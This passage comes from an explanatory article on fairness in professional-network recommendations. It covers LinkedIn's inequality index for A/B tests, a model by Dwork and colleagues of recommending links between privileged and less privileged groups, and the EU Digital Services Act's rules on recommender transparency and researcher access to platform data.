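For version A, the average of the square roots is (1 + 2 + 2 + 3)/4 = 2, and squaring this gives 4. The index is therefore 1 − 4/4.5, or 0.11. Someone with this view of inequality would be just as happy if every user gained four connections, even though the total would be 11% lower.

LinkedIn can choose $\varepsilon$ by asking decision-makers how much they would give up for a more equal result. Suppose one user visits the site 90 times and another visits ten times. A manager who considers 80 visits split equally just as good as these 100 has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5.

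In an A/B test, LinkedIn subtracts the index for users without the new feature from the index for users with it. A difference of +0.01 means someone with the chosen $\varepsilon$ would rather give up about 1% of visits than launch the feature.

The index can also fall within an experiment while rising across the whole site. Suppose eight users visit once a week, one visits four times and one visits nine times. LinkedIn tests a feature on the last two, and the user who visited four times now visits nine times. The index for those two falls to zero, but the index for all ten rises from 0.20 to 0.25 because the other eight are now further behind. Saint-Jacques and colleagues therefore also estimate what would happen to the whole site if everyone in the target group got the feature.

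Each month, LinkedIn staff reviewed the experiments with the largest effects on inequality and met the teams responsible. They often found that the effects were unintended. One promotion did not, on average, harm other parts of the site, but it made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it. According to Fortune (2020), the company applied these tests even to changes in a page's background colour.

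The index doesn't show who gained or lost, so it wouldn't change if women and men swapped places but the numbers stayed the same. LinkedIn therefore also compared groups, including people with strong and weak networks. As with other A/B tests of friend recommendations, links between the two halves of the experiment can distort the result.

### Could recommendations make job networks fairer?

Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks through Link Recommendations*, study what would happen if a site deliberately recommended links between advantaged and disadvantaged people. In their model, everyone needs one opportunity, such as a job. People who receive more than one pass the extras to random contacts, one each. Making a link takes time and effort unless the site recommends it. Nobody prefers their own group.

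Suppose there are equal numbers of privileged and less privileged people. Each privileged person has a 50% chance of receiving three opportunities, and each less privileged person has a 10% chance of receiving two. Otherwise, they receive none. An opportunity is worth 1, and making a link without a recommendation reduces each person's payoff by 0.13.

| Situation | Privileged | Less privileged | Ratio |
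|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| Network without recommendations | 0.62 | 0.10 | 6.2 |
| One recommended link to the other group | 0.645 | 0.55 | 1.2 |

(The values are the chance of getting an opportunity minus the cost of links.)

Without recommendations, privileged people link to one another in pairs. Nobody links to a less privileged person, because the chance of receiving an opportunity from them is too small to justify the link. The network therefore increases inequality even though nobody is prejudiced.

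With the recommendations, privileged people keep their existing links and each gain one to someone in the other group. Anyone who receives three opportunities can now use one and pass on two, so fewer go to waste. Both groups benefit in this example, but the less privileged group gains far more.

Dwork and colleagues prove that recommending only links between groups reduces inequality if the disadvantaged group's chances are poor enough and links take little enough effort. Under somewhat different conditions, including good chances for privileged people, these recommendations also raise both the average benefit and the worst-off person's benefit compared with making no recommendations. More recommendations aren't always better, because contacts may end up competing for the same opportunities.

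The result depends on people accepting the links and passing on opportunities without favouring their own group. A site would also need to know who was disadvantaged. Mixing groups doesn't always help. Dwork and colleagues cite a model by Chika Okafor in which the groups start out equal but people prefer their own group. In that model, complete separation produces equal outcomes, while partial mixing shifts opportunities from the minority to the majority.

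### What EU law lets users and researchers do

The EU's Digital Services Act defines recommender systems broadly enough to include account suggestions. Platforms, except those run by small companies, must explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options users have to change them. Meta publishes such an explanation in *Facebook People You May Know AI system*, but warns that the models and their inputs change frequently.

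Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Friend-of-friend suggestions probably count as profiling, because they use a person's contacts to predict who that person will want to follow. One alternative, showing everyone the same list of famous accounts, could make popularity bias worse.

Researchers studying risks to society can apply to a national regulator for access to the largest platforms' internal data. Rules adopted in 2025 list examples of what they may request, including data on users' networks, recommendation data and the results of A/B tests. This access could help with problems that are hard to study from outside. For example, *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2026), which examined LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters, had to infer people's demographic groups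 and could observe only part of the system. But the law doesn't let researchers make a platform run a new experiment, so they can request results only from tests the company has chosen to run.
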